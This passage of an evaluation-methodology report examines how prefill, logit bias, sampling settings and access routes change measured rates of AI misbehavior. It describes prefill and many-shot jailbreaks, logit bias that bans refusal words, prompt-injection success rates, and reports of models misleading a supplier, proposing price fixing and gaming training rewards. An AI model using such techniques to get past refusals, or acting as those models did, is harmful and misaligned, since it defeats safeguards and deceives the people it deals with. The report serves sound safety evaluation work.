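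Using 3,700 requests, Eshra and colleagues estimated a 0.023% probability that Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium effort would write a reply of at least 6,000 tokens. Plain sampling would find about one such reply on average in that many requests. Reply length shows whether the search is getting closer to its target, but if a model never sabotages research in testing, there may be no sign of which requests bring it closer to doing so. The results also depend on the choice of prompts. Changing the small model that generated them shifted some estimates by a factor of up to 100, and Claude's provider blocked 73% of the initial prompts. Eshra and colleagues warn against reading their figures as rates in deployment.

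The case for special access is therefore strongest for rare, short outputs with serious consequences, such as a command that turns off monitoring. A developer could let vetted evaluators submit a reply and receive its total log-probability, without restoring log-probabilities for every customer. This would reduce but not eliminate the risk of distillation, because comparing the totals for similar replies reveals the probabilities of individual tokens.

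Special access also makes evaluators depend on the company they are testing. The developer decides who gets access and for which models, and the institute reportedly had no such access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. Researchers without this access can't reproduce the results.

### Using logit bias to reach rare branches

Logit bias could help outside testers sample rare behavior. If misbehavior usually follows a particular, unlikely first token, the tester can raise that token's score and see what the model writes next.

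The correction is simple for the first token alone, because a bias of b multiplies that token's odds by eᵇ. Suppose a tester applies a bias of +7 and the token opens 300 of 1,000 replies. Its odds under the bias are 0.43. Dividing those odds by e⁷ (about 1,097) gives an original probability of about 0.04%, with a sampling error of about 14% of that estimate in either direction at 95% confidence. Without the bias, the tester would expect the token to open fewer than one in 1,000 replies.

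Correcting the rate for complete replies is harder, because the bias acts at every position. Let p be the token's unbiased probability at a given position. The weight for the whole reply is:

w = e^(−bk) × Π [1 + p(eᵇ − 1)]

Here k is the number of times the biased token appears, and the product runs over every position in the reply. The tester therefore needs the token's log-probability at every position, which APIs that accept logit bias often don't provide. The weights can also become unstable, a problem Yang and colleagues describe for importance sampling in general. A 1% discrepancy per token compounds to a factor of about 145 over 500 tokens.

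Someone running an open-weight model can avoid most of this by applying the bias only to the first token. Angell and colleagues similarly let the unsafe model write the opening and the original model write the rest. Extreme biases cause a different problem. A bias of +100 on one token practically eliminates replies that start any other way. Weighting can't recover misbehavior that never appears in the sample, so the corrected rate is then only a lower bound.

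An uncorrected logit-bias result resembles prefill susceptibility, since it shows what the model does after someone has steered it into text it would rarely produce. Published propensity work makes almost no use of logit bias. Angell and colleagues list prompting, further training and other ways to build an unsafe model for sampling, but not logit bias. A tester who tries it should first check that the corrected rate agrees with the rate from plain sampling, using a behavior common enough to measure both ways.

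## Which of these controls do developers and evaluators test today?

Prefill is the only low-level control that Anthropic scores separately when it audits its models for misalignment, and since February 2026 that score has covered only full-turn prefill. In its recent system cards, Anthropic doesn't score prefill when it compares Claude with other companies' models. The company also varies how much its models reason, but its descriptions of the audit don't mention varying logit bias, temperature or top-p. The UK AI Security Institute reports the temperature at which it tests, but it used only one.

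### Claude Opus 4 and partial-turn prefill

Anthropic discussed prefill as a kind of jailbreak in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In its example, a user asks for help making explosives, the model refuses and the user becomes combative. The caller then writes the start of the next reply, in which the model seems to change its mind and starts giving instructions. The model continues with several paragraphs of detailed advice.

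In a dedicated internal test, Anthropic found this weakness to be "quite serious" in an early version of Opus 4. After Anthropic made changes to address it, the weakness was "only slightly worse" than in earlier models. Anthropic gave no rate for either version, but it did give one for many-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker shows the model a long dialogue where the assistant repeatedly does harmful things, then makes a new harmful request. On one test, Opus 4 acted on such requests about 25% of the time, almost exactly as often as Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 3. Many-shot jailbreaking is full-turn prefill on a large scale if the attacker enters the dialogue as earlier turns of the conversation.

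Anthropic argued that the weakness didn't undermine its protections against the most dangerous kinds of misuse, because those include safeguards outside the model.

The same card describes two other uses of prefill. One was to show how much effort an attack takes. The final version of Opus 4 very rarely acted on harmful instructions in a system prompt. When it did, the tester had generally added a long prefill, which usually had to go into every turn and often had to include expert knowledge that typical users would lack. A developer can use these details to judge who could carry out the attack, which would not be possible from a success rate alone.

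The other use was diagnostic. An early version of Opus 4 sometimes recited details from a published experiment about a fictional company, such as instructions to play down animal welfare. In one case the user had only asked "How are you?", and the caller had prefilled the reply with a formatting tag from that experiment. Anthropic traced the problem to about 150,000 of the experiment's transcripts in the model's training data. The recitations also appeared without prefill, in answers to questions about animal welfare.

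### How the automated audit works

Prefill is now part of a much larger automated audit. Anthropic's staff write most of the scenario descriptions. An investigator model uses each description to probe the tested model, and a judge model then scores the transcript on several dozen kinds of behavior.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on about 1,450 scenarios, giving each one to two investigator models, for a total of about 2,900 investigations. One investigator was a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.8, which lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic expected it to be especially good at using harmful prefills to draw out misuse. The other was Mythos 5 itself, which is good at simulating ordinary users. Claude Mythos Preview was the judge.

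The investigator can write the system prompt, play the user, invent tools and their results, adjust the reasoning settings and prefill the tested model's turns. It can also rewind the conversation and try something else, so one investigation may contain dozens of separate conversations. In some scenarios, the tested model works with real software on an isolated computer.

The audit also uses prefilled history in scenarios unrelated to jailbreaks. Some programming scenarios start from real sessions inside Anthropic, and for Mythos 5 the company added 86 scenarios prefilled with real sessions that offered particularly good opportunities to undermine Anthropic and its safety work. Using real sessions makes the scenarios more realistic, but it affects what the overall score means. The score for misaligned behavior averages over ordinary conversations, conversations prefilled with a real session,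 and conversations in which the investigator has written harmful turns for the model, so it measures neither the model's default rate of misaligned behavior nor its susceptibility to prefill.

The audit has kept growing, and Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes about 4,100 investigations based on about 2,100 scenarios. The investigator can still prefill turns and adjust the reasoning settings.

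### The change of scope in February 2026

When Anthropic stopped accepting partial-turn prefill with Claude Opus 4.6, it also changed its testing to measure only full-turn prefill, explaining that end users could no longer use the partial-turn kind on that model. It defines its "full-turn prefill susceptibility" score as concerning behavior after the auditor has inserted harmful turns in the tested model's voice. The score therefore excludes partial-turn prefill, which Anthropic calls the "more powerful" technique.

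Anthropic didn't take partial-turn prefill away from the investigator, since it gives some modest help in getting a model to describe itself. It made two other changes:

- It told the judge that what Opus 4.6 does after a partial-turn prefill isn't an opportunity for real misuse, and so shouldn't count toward many of the scores.
- It told the investigator to use more full-turn prefill and less partial-turn prefill than in earlier audits, whichever model it was testing.

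Anthropic describes the note to the judge only for Opus 4.6. If the judge got no such note for Claude Opus 4.5, the same harmful reply to the same partial-turn prefill could count against Opus 4.5 but not against Opus 4.6. That is reasonable if the scores are meant to measure each model's exposure to misuse, because customers can still send such a prefill to Opus 4.5. But a lower misuse score for Opus 4.6 could then come partly from a change in the API rather than in the model's behavior.

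The table shows the direction of each prefill result that Anthropic has described.

| Model | Kind of prefill | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Partial-turn | Slightly worse than earlier models |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Full-turn | Slightly better than Opus 4.5 |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Full-turn | Worse than Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, about the same as Sonnet 4.6 |
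| Claude Sonnet 5, 2026 | Presumably full-turn | Slightly worse than Sonnet 4.6 |

The Sonnet 5 result is a good argument for scoring prefill separately, because an overall score would have hidden a slight decline. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 resisted misuse better than Sonnet 4.6, showed less risky behavior on its own initiative and improved in several other respects, but became slightly more susceptible to prefill and harmful system prompts.

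Mythos 5 also continued misaligned actions more readily when a prefill presented them as the model's own idea. Anthropic saw this in its own tests and in the UK institute's continuation test, and considers the behavior neither fully new nor actively dangerous.

These results can't be combined into a single trend, because Anthropic updates the scenarios, investigators, judge and grading criteria between model generations. It tests all the models within one card in the same way, so the comparison between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 is sound. Mythos 5 matched Sonnet 4.6 in one audit, and Sonnet 5 did slightly worse than Sonnet 4.6 in another, but this doesn't show that Sonnet 5 is more susceptible than Mythos 5.

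### What the prefill score can and can't tell a reader

The audit's scores are averages on a scale from 1 to 10, so they don't show how often a model misbehaves. A model that scores 1 in 95% of investigations and 9 in the other 5% averages 1.4. So does a model that scores 1 in 60% and 2 in the other 40%, even though the first model sometimes does something very serious and the second often does something trivial. Anthropic acknowledges this problem and published more detailed charts for Opus 4.6 that separate severity from frequency.

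The judge assigns a prefill score only when the investigator has used prefill, and the investigator decides when to do that. If it uses prefill mainly after the tested model has refused, a cautious model that refuses many mild requests would get prefills in mild scenarios, while a more permissive model would get them only in the most extreme ones. The two models' prefill scores would then come from different mixes of scenarios, even though both models started from the same list. Nothing Anthropic has published shows that this happened, but a fixed set of prefilled histories would rule it out.

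The audit is also too small to measure rare behavior. The Opus 4.6 audit used around 100,000 model queries, which Anthropic notes is vastly fewer than in a full deployment, so it is certain to miss some very rare failures. Even if none of 4,100 investigations showed a behavior, the 95% upper limit on its rate would be about 0.07% of investigations, and that limit would apply only to scenarios like those in the audit. Anthropic also found in an exercise that people had to read the transcripts, because scores alone didn't reliably separate dangerously misaligned test models from merely erratic ones.

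Anthropic says the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute values depend on which scenarios it chose. The prefill score can therefore show that Mythos 5 is more susceptible than Opus 4.8, but not whether either model is below a red line defined as a frequency.

### Testing what outside users can send

Anthropic's choices amount to a rule that misuse tests should count what outside users can send. In 2025 developers could prefill a reply through the API, so Anthropic tested partial-turn prefill and treated the results as a real weakness. After customers lost that option, Anthropic stopped counting partial-turn results as misuse but kept scoring full-turn prefill, which customers can still send.

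The rule makes sense for misuse, because a customer can't carry out an attack that the API rejects. It works less well for testing what a model does on its own initiative, because a prefill can stand in for a position the model might reach by itself, even if no customer could put it there. Anthropic seems to accept this, since its 86 prefilled scenarios concern the use of Mythos 5 inside the company, where staff have more access than customers. Its tests of destructive behavior also restart real sessions partway through.

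Outside users may also have different levels of access. Anthropic describes partial-turn prefill on Opus 4.6 and newer models as "not generally available" to external users, which leaves room for exceptions, such as a trusted partner or an outside evaluator with special access. For older models that still accept partial-turn prefill, a full-turn score would understate what customers can do.

If applied consistently, the rule would also cover sampling settings for some models. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a comparison model in the Mythos 5 audit, and customers can set its temperature and top-p. Anthropic's list of what the investigator can change includes neither setting. The list may be incomplete, but readers have no reason to assume that Sonnet 4.6's published scores hold at every temperature. The rule doesn't cover logit bias or log-probabilities for Anthropic, because its public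 API has never offered them.

### The bare model and the model behind its safeguards

Most of Anthropic's June results describe Mythos 5 without the extra safeguards that surround Fable 5. Anthropic also ran a smaller audit with safeguards on, in which it tested Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 behind the filters that its products used in early June. The two audits differ in several ways:

| | Main audit | Safeguards-on audit |
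|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic tested | Mythos 5 alone | Fable 5 with its filters and fallback model |
| Investigations per model | About 2,900 | About 440 |
| Scenarios | Misuse, misaligned behavior and ordinary use | Attempts at misuse only |
| Investigators | Helpful-only Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 | Helpful-only Opus 4.8 |
| Limit on the investigator | None stated | 50 actions |

Fable 5 seemed less susceptible to misuse than the other two models, but in over half of the transcripts, one of its filters triggered and Opus 4.8 took over. The result therefore describes two models combined with a set of filters, which is what the public would encounter in Anthropic's apps. It doesn't measure how Fable 5 responds to harmful requests on its own. It also doesn't quite describe the API, which by default doesn't switch to another model automatically.

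The main audit applies to organizations that use Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards, and to any harmful request that Fable 5's filters miss. It may also be the better guide to misaligned behavior that Fable 5 initiates itself. Fable 5's new filters look for topics such as cybersecurity, biology and the development of advanced AI models, so there is no obvious reason for them to trigger when the model lies about a price or deletes the wrong file. In Andon Labs' simulated businesses, Fable 5 misled a supplier and proposed fixing prices with competitors. None of those tests triggered a fallback, so all the behavior Andon Labs saw came from the underlying model.

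Safeguards can even change which model looks safer. Anthropic tested several models as they used a web browser, with hostile instructions hidden in the pages. Each attacker made 10 attempts in each of 129 environments. These are the success rates per attempt with reasoning on:

| Model | Without safeguards | With the safeguards then in use | With updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 6.5% | 0% |
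| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 0.08% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0% |

Without safeguards, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 were about equally vulnerable to attacks. With the same safeguards on, attacks succeeded 13 times as often against Mythos 5 as against Opus 4.8. Mythos Preview was by far the most resistant of the three without safeguards, but Opus 4.8 was more resistant than Mythos Preview with them on. Results for the bare models therefore can't predict how finished products will rank, and a good result with safeguards on gives little information about the underlying model.

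Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the models released in November, which share one underlying model, with extra safeguards on Fable. Testers still have to choose between versions and state which one a rate describes.

### Reasoning effort and temperature

Customers can set reasoning effort on many models, and although it isn't a low-level control, it affects how models behave. Anthropic reported in the Opus 4 card that the model responded harmfully to about 2.1% of plainly harmful requests without extended reasoning and 1.1% with it. Anthropic later found that turning reasoning off or setting the effort to low made Opus 4.6 more likely to comply with harmful requests.

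Reasoning can make a model more or less vulnerable to attack, so a tester can't assume that the same reasoning setting always gives the worst case. In the browser tests without safeguards, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time with reasoning and 17.8% without it. In a similar test of models using a computer's graphical interface, reasoning made little difference to Opus 4.8 (7.1% with it, 6.2% without) and slightly lowered the success rate against Sonnet 4.6 (12.0% with it, 14.4% without).

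The UK AI Security Institute is more specific than Anthropic about its settings. In its summary for the June card, it reports running every model at a temperature of 1.0 and with very high reasoning effort. It tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5, and repeated its tests of the other models on their release versions.

The institute tested Claude Opus 4.7 at the only temperature customers can use. It also used very high reasoning effort, but many customers choose lower settings, and the published results don't show whether the model would sabotage research more often or less often at lower effort. Testing at very high effort still makes sense if the main worry is a capable research agent inside an AI company, which would probably run at that setting.

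### Petri and other developers

Anthropic's audit uses tools built around Claude, so it isn't suited to comparing models from different companies. To compare them, Anthropic adapted the audit into Petri, which the nonprofit Meridian Labs now maintains. Petri has fewer scenarios than the audit. It also lacks real tools, which Anthropic says makes it especially hard to keep the interactions realistic.

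Meridian Labs and the UK institute ran the comparison in the Mythos 5 card with Petri 3.0 and 173 scenarios. They used investigators from two companies and judges from three, and averaged the judges' scores. This reduces the chance that a judge favors models from its own company. They reported six scores:

- misaligned behavior
- stated awareness of being tested
- cooperation with misuse
- deception of the user
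- sycophancy
- encouragement of delusions

Mythos 5 tied with other recent Claude models for the best result among publicly accessible models on nearly all of these six behaviors. An earlier comparison for Opus 4.6 used Petri 2.0 and covered the same behaviors.

None of the six covers prefill, one of the few areas where Anthropic found Mythos 5 weaker than its recent models. The Petri results show Mythos 5 leading the field but omit this weakness. They also don't show whether GPT or Gemini models are more or less susceptible than Claude to invented earlier turns.

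A comparison across companies would have to use full-turn prefill, the only kind that all three companies' newer models accept. An investigator could then give every model the same invented history.

The Petri results describe how other companies' models behave, but they don't show which controls OpenAI or Google DeepMind use in their own tests for misalignment. If both companies followed Anthropic's rule, they would have different lists of controls to test. OpenAI, for example, would have to test logit bias on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, whereas Google would have no reason to vary the temperature on Gemini 3.6 Flash. Readers could therefore compare the companies' results only if both listed the controls they tested.

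### Laws and codes of practice

Anthropic has outside evaluators test different versions of a model, for example with and without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. This testing is part of its compliance framework for the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). Choosing which versions to test doesn't settle which API settings the evaluators should use.

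A developer could reasonably count the ability to prefill a reply among the affordances that the EU code requires it to consider. On that reading, a company that offers customers prefill or logit bias should consider how they affect the risk, but it might reasonably decide that a control with little effect on serious risks needs only a brief check.

SB 53 relies more on disclosure. Large developers have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarize their risk assessments when they release a new model. For these summaries to be useful, readers need to know which configurations the tests covered. Anthropic provides this information for its prefill score, explaining in a footnote to the definition that the score excludes partial-turn prefill and that most outside users can't send one. Without that footnote, a reader could easily assume that a good score covered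 partial-turn prefill too.

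## How should a tester decide which controls to include?

A tester can count a control in the main misbehavior rate, report a separate rate for it, or use it only to investigate the model. The choice depends on who can use the control, how much of the misbehavior the caller writes, and what the red line is supposed to limit. No established standard covers low-level controls, and there are good arguments for and against including them.

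### The case for including them

The simplest argument for including a control is that customers can send requests that use it. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary code of practice, lists model configurations among the sources of risk that developers should consider. It also tells developers to match the methods of likely attackers and the ways they expect people to use the model. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of a language model that runs on people's own devices, similarly concludes that audits should cover the configuration people can deploy, not only the benchmarked one. However, customers may rarely send some of these requests, and a test that gives rare requests the same weight as ordinary use will mislead most readers.

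A harmful response, such as working instructions for making a poison, is just as dangerous with a prefill as without one, but the remedy differs. A developer can stop prefilled misbehavior by blocking prefill, whereas a model that starts misbehaving by itself needs more training or closer supervision. If the tester combines both cases into a single rate, the developer can't tell which problem they have.

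A provider can restore a control it has removed. GPT-5 rejected custom temperature and top-p settings and requests for log-probabilities. GPT-5.2 supports all three when reasoning effort is "none", according to OpenAI guidance quoted in *GPT 5.2 not working with reusable prompts in responses api*, a thread on its developer forum. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* lists "none" as the default, so customers got these controls back without changing anything. A developer can respond that it will test a control before restoring it, and the EU code would probably require this if the change materially affected the risk. Such testing would cover planned changes, but not a control that comes back through a bug or a cloud partner's mistake.

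Finally, someone could steal the weights, or the developer could release them, and anyone who has the weights can use prefill. The EU code treats vulnerability to theft and to the removal of guardrails as sources of risk. But a thief could also retrain the model to stop refusing, which is a stronger attack than prefill. The risk of theft is therefore a better reason to test a version without safety training than to include prefill in a hosted model's main rate. If the developer plans to release the weights, it should test prefill as well, because users will be able to use it from the day of release.

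### The case against including them

The main objection is that the caller wrote part of the misbehavior, so the result doesn't show how often the model would start it. This is a good reason to keep such runs out of the default rate, but they can still be informative. Wang and colleagues built their continuation test mainly to stress-test whether a model steers back after its context shows misalignment. They argue that a misaligned model would have trouble passing consistently. It would have to object to every inserted history without ever objecting to misbehavior it had really begun.

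Realistic tests often contain text that the tested model didn't write. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had a new model write the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations with an older model. Any earlier replies by the older model were a form of full-turn prefill. Even so, the researchers estimate that their largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been only about 2.5-fold if they had reproduced the live environment perfectly. These were ordinary conversations, and a history full of sabotage could distort the result much more.

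Another objection is that the tester chooses the prefills, and that choice can determine the result, as it did in Kwon's study. Ordinary test prompts have the same weakness to a lesser degree. A tester can make the rate reproducible by fixing the prefills in advance, using the same ones for every model and publishing the result for each. But a fixed set doesn't show what an attacker could achieve by searching for better prefills.

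The number of combinations grows quickly as controls are added. Three prefill conditions, three temperatures, three top-p values and five reasoning levels make 135 configurations. At 3,000 runs each, enough to test a limit of 0.1%, they require 405,000 runs. Changing one setting at a time from the default leaves 11 configurations and 33,000 runs. This can miss interactions between settings, so the tester should add the few combinations that seem most likely to matter, such as prefill with reasoning turned off.

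Testing many configurations also makes the worst result look worse than it is. Suppose all 135 configurations have the same true misbehavior rate of 0.05%. With 3,000 runs each, there is about a 92% chance that at least one produces five or more cases of misbehavior, a measured rate of at least 0.17%. The tester should rerun the worst configuration with new samples before reporting its rate.

Including more controls can also make models harder to compare, because providers offer different ones. But default settings already differ, since GPT-5.2 doesn't reason by default and GPT-6.1 Terra does. A tester can compare models on their default rates and on full-turn prefill with identical histories, then separately report results from controls that only one API allows.

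### Three treatments

Most of these arguments are compatible if the tester doesn't treat every control in the same way. A reasonable scheme, though not an established one, has three treatments:

- Main rate: the tester includes requests that use the control, in proportion to their share of real use.
- Separate rate: the tester reports a susceptibility rate with its own test set and, if there is a red line, its own limit.
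- Instrument only: the tester uses the control to find or measure misbehavior, but doesn't present the result as a rate that users would encounter.

A tester should mainly consider whether the model still writes all of the misbehavior itself. It does so at any temperature, so runs with different sampling settings belong in the main rate. Runs with a harmless prefill, such as the opening brace of a JSON reply, belong there too. Runs where the prefill begins an act of sabotage or agrees to a harmful request need a separate rate, because the tester has written part of the misbehavior.

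Logit bias can steer a model toward misbehavior, as when a caller bans the usual refusal words, but a developer may also use it simply to make the model choose between two labels. Log-probabilities are only a measuring tool, because they don't change the reply. They can still help an attacker refine a jailbreak, so a tester should let simulated attackers read log-probabilities wherever customers can.

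| Control | Open to all | Open to some accounts | Removed | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prefill | Main rate | Main rate for those accounts | Leave out | Main rate |
| Partial-turn prefill that starts the misbehavior | Separate rate | Separate rate for those accounts | Instrument only | Separate rate |
| Full-turn prefill that contains misbehavior | Separate rate | Separate rate for those accounts | Instrument only, unless the model takes over other models' conversations | Separate rate |
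| Sampling settings | Main rate, after screening | Main rate for those accounts, after screening | Default only | Main rate, including extreme values |
| Logit bias for ordinary tasks | Main rate, after screening | Main rate for those accounts, after screening | Leave out | Main rate |
| Logit bias against refusals | Separate rate | Separate rate for those accounts | Instrument only | Separate rate |
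| Log-probabilities | Instrument only | Instrument only | Instrument only, with special access | Instrument only |

If only some accounts can use a control, their share of traffic may be a poor guide to the control's importance, especially if the accounts belong to the AI company's own staff. The tester should report who has access and give a separate rate for those users.

For a removed control, this scheme gives the same result as Anthropic's decision not to count partial-turn prefill as misuse on Claude Opus 4.6. Before applying the scheme, the tester should check that customers can't get the same effect another way, since some routes remain. Evaluators may still have access to a control that customers have lost. Under the European Commission's code, developers should give evaluation teams access to raw model outputs such as logits where appropriate, taking security risks into account.

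Open weights are the hardest case because nobody can see how people use the downloaded copies. An average weighted by traffic would be based on guesses, so before release the developer should publish the rate for each configuration and treat the highest as one a determined user can obtain.

### Screening out settings that barely matter

Many settings will turn out to make little difference, and a tester can drop them after a screening test. Finding no statistically significant difference isn't enough, because a small test can miss a large effect. The tester should decide in advance how much of an increase would matter, then check whether the data rule out an increase of that size. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the increase is roughly:

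U = (p₁ − p₀) + 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₀(1 − p₀)/n]

p₀ is the measured misbehavior rate at the default setting, p₁ is the rate at the new setting, and n is the number of runs at each. Suppose the tester would accept an increase of up to 1 percentage point. With 10 cases of misbehavior in 500 runs at the default and 11 in 500 at the new setting, U is about 2.0 points, so the tester can't drop the new setting. With 100 and 105 cases in 5,000 runs each, U is about 0.7 points, so the tester can drop it. The formula assumes that the runs are independent, so repeated runs of a few scenarios will make U too small.

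*Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of what language models say about themselves, used a similar approach to check whether an advantage was negligible. Before the main test, it used separate data to set the margin at one fifth of the score of its strongest method of questioning models. It then reported the upper end of the confidence interval, rather than only whether the result was statistically significant.

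Screening for rare behavior takes many runs. If the default rate is 0.02%, ruling out an increase of 0.01 percentage points takes about 154,000 runs per setting, even if the measured rates are identical. The tester may have to screen on a milder, more common kind of misbehavior and assume that the setting affects the rare behavior in the same way.

Temperature is an obvious candidate for screening. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, a November study by Klem and Peters (2026), provides relevant evidence. They collected 57,000 responses by sending the same requests to four models through consumer apps and APIs. The requests came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong.

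For 1,000 posts whose authors the forum had judged to be at fault, GPT-4o graded whether each model validated the author, softened its criticism or accepted the author's framing. Klem and Peters also presented 1,000 other conflicts from both sides, and counted the model as sycophantic if it told both people they were in the right. These are the overall rates of sycophancy:

| Model | API | App |
|---|---|---|
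| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

DeepSeek sided with both people in 82.3% of conflicts through the API but only 43.0% through its app, an even larger difference than in the overall rates.

Klem and Peters then repeated the comparison with the API temperature set to zero for every model except ChatGPT, which doesn't allow this. This gave 12 comparisons across three models and four kinds of sycophancy. In all 12, the conclusion about whether the app and API differed significantly stayed the same. The direction of the difference changed in only one, where the difference was small and not significant with either temperature setting.

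This is encouraging for a tester who wants to drop temperature, but Klem and Peters didn't measure the effect of temperature itself. They compared the app with each API setting, but not the two API settings with each other. Temperature could have moved a rate by several points without changing any of the 12 conclusions. The study also covers only one kind of misbehavior, in advice about personal conflicts, and can't show which features of the apps caused the differences.

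Temperature may also matter. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and found that refusal decisions flipped between runs 7.8% of the time at temperature 0 and 19.4% of the time at temperature 1. Flips in both directions could leave the average refusal rate unchanged, but they make a single run less reliable. One run agreed with the result of many runs 98.7% of the time when the software always picked the most likely token, and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1. A tester who drops temperature from the list of configurations still needs several runs per scenario.

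The access route, meaning whether the tester reaches the model through a client program or the provider's API, may deserve more attention than temperature. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (July 2026), Won, Jang and Kim tested nine models on 18 dilemmas, such as workplace trade-offs, in which neither option broke the rules. They collected 40 one-letter answers per dilemma from each model. For six of the models, they compared answers obtained through a client program with answers from the provider's API.

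Switching from Anthropic's subscription client to its API changed how often four Claude models chose a given option by an average of 17 to 31 percentage points across the dilemmas. The change was 1 and 5 points for two GPT models used through a client that signs in with a user's account. With only 40 answers per dilemma, chance could produce an average change of up to about 9 points, so the GPT results are consistent with no effect. But a different client moved GPT-5.5 by 25 points, so the small changes don't show that the access route never affects GPT models.

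The client's hidden system prompt may partly explain why results through the client differ from results through the API. Claude Opus 4.8 refused to choose in 10.3% of cases through the API but never through the client. When Won and colleagues added a generic agent system prompt to their API requests, the refusals stopped and the choices moved by 17 points, though not toward the client's results.

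Some of the movement also came from a failure of the test. Even after the researchers swapped the options, Opus 4.8 mostly gave the same letter in 61% of dilemmas through the client, compared with 39% through the API. So the client made the model seem neutral when it often wasn't responding to the content. The dilemmas don't measure misbehavior, and there were only 18 of them, but the changes were large enough to justify treating the client and its system prompt as part of the configuration.

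A screening result applies to one model and one access route. A tester may learn more by running the same scenarios through both the API and the app than by spending the whole budget on varying the temperature through the API.

### How the wording of a red line decides the result

Suppose that a hypothetical model receives 10 million requests in a month, and 0.1% of them use prefill. The model misbehaves in 0.02% of requests without prefill and 1.4% of requests with it. The traffic-weighted rate is the sum of each configuration's misbehavior rate rₖ multiplied by its share of requests wₖ:

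r = Σₖ wₖ × rₖ = 0.999 × 0.02% + 0.001 × 1.4% ≈ 0.021%

| | Requests | Misbehavior rate | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without prefill | 9,990,000 | 0.02% | 1,998 |
| With prefill | 10,000 | 1.4% | 140 |
| All requests | 10,000,000 | 0.021% | 2,138 |

The developer has set a red line at 0.1%. On average, the model is well below it. But the rate with prefill is 14 times the limit, so the verdict depends on what the red line covers:

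| Red line | Relevant figure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1% of requests without low-level controls | 0.02% | Met |
| Below 0.1% of all requests | 0.021% | Met |
| Below 0.1% in every configuration that customers can use | 1.4% | Crossed |
| Below 0.1% for every customer | 1.4% for a customer who always uses prefill | Crossed |
| Fewer than 1,000 cases a month | 2,138 cases | Crossed |

The traffic-weighted rate suits accidental harm, such as deleted files, because it predicts how many accidents will occur. For deliberate misuse, the limit should apply to the worst configuration an attacker can reach, because the attacker will choose whichever configuration works best, however rarely other people use it. A limit for each customer makes sense if a few products send all the prefilled requests, since their users would face the 1.4% rate every time.

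At these misbehavior rates, the average would reach the 0.1% limit if about 5.8% of requests used prefill. A single large customer could raise prefill use to that level without any change to the model.

To estimate both rates, the tester should sample requests with and without prefill separately and combine the results afterwards. A random sample of 10,000 requests would contain only about 10 with prefill, and probably none of those would show misbehavior. If the tester instead ran 1,000 requests with prefill, about 14 would show misbehavior, which would put the rate roughly between 0.8% and 2.3%.

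A developer could use real traffic to estimate the rate without prefill. Williams and colleagues did this with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. In the example, a fivefold underestimate would put the true average at about 0.107%, not 0.021%, so the model would cross the limit on average too. Their largest miss for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual figure was 35.2.

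Williams and colleagues excluded API traffic, where customers use prefill and sampling settings. A developer would need its own API logs to find out how many requests use each control. Outside evaluators don't have those logs, so they should report separate rates with and without prefill and show how the average changes with the share of prefilled requests.

### What to report

Existing reporting standards cover part of what readers need. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, asks developers to state how they prompted the model, which sampling strategy they used, and which tools and resource limits applied. For a propensity test that might involve low-level controls, a report should state:

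- the exact model name in the API request, any version or snapshot identifier, and the dates of the test
- the access route, including the client program, the type of account, the system prompt and any safeguards
- the value of every setting, and how the tester confirmed that it took effect
- who or what wrote each prefill, whether the tester chose it before seeing results, and the full text or a sample
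- the number of runs and the misbehavior rate for each configuration, and the traffic shares behind any average
- the controls that the tester left out, and why

*PentestEval* (2025), a test of hacking skills, is a useful example of how to record settings. It gives the exact identifier for each model and leaves most settings at the provider's default. It also states where a default has no published value or a setting is unsupported or deprecated. Dates matter because model versions often change within weeks, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) notes. Reports change too, so a report needs its own version date and list of changes. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 lists corrections or updates on three dates in February 2026 alone.

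Testers need to confirm that their settings reach the model, because other software can change a request along the way. OpenRouter has an option to send a request only to providers that support all the request's settings, but it is off by default. LiteLLM's *Drop Unsupported Params* explains how to remove settings that a provider doesn't accept, and uses logit bias as an example.

A toolkit can also change a prefill without raising an error. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) describes an update to Agno, a toolkit for building AI agents. Agno now adds a user message at the end of a conversation if the last message is from the assistant and the Claude model doesn't support prefill. A tester who meant to measure partial-turn prefill would get a full-turn prefill instead. The tester could see the change in the raw API request.

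The list of excluded controls should separate those that users can't reach from those that the tester didn't have time to test. For example, if the API rejected partial-turn prefill on December 1, that is a reason to leave prefill out of the main rate. Testing only the default temperature, however, leaves a gap in the results unless the tester can point to a screening test on the same model.

### When to test again

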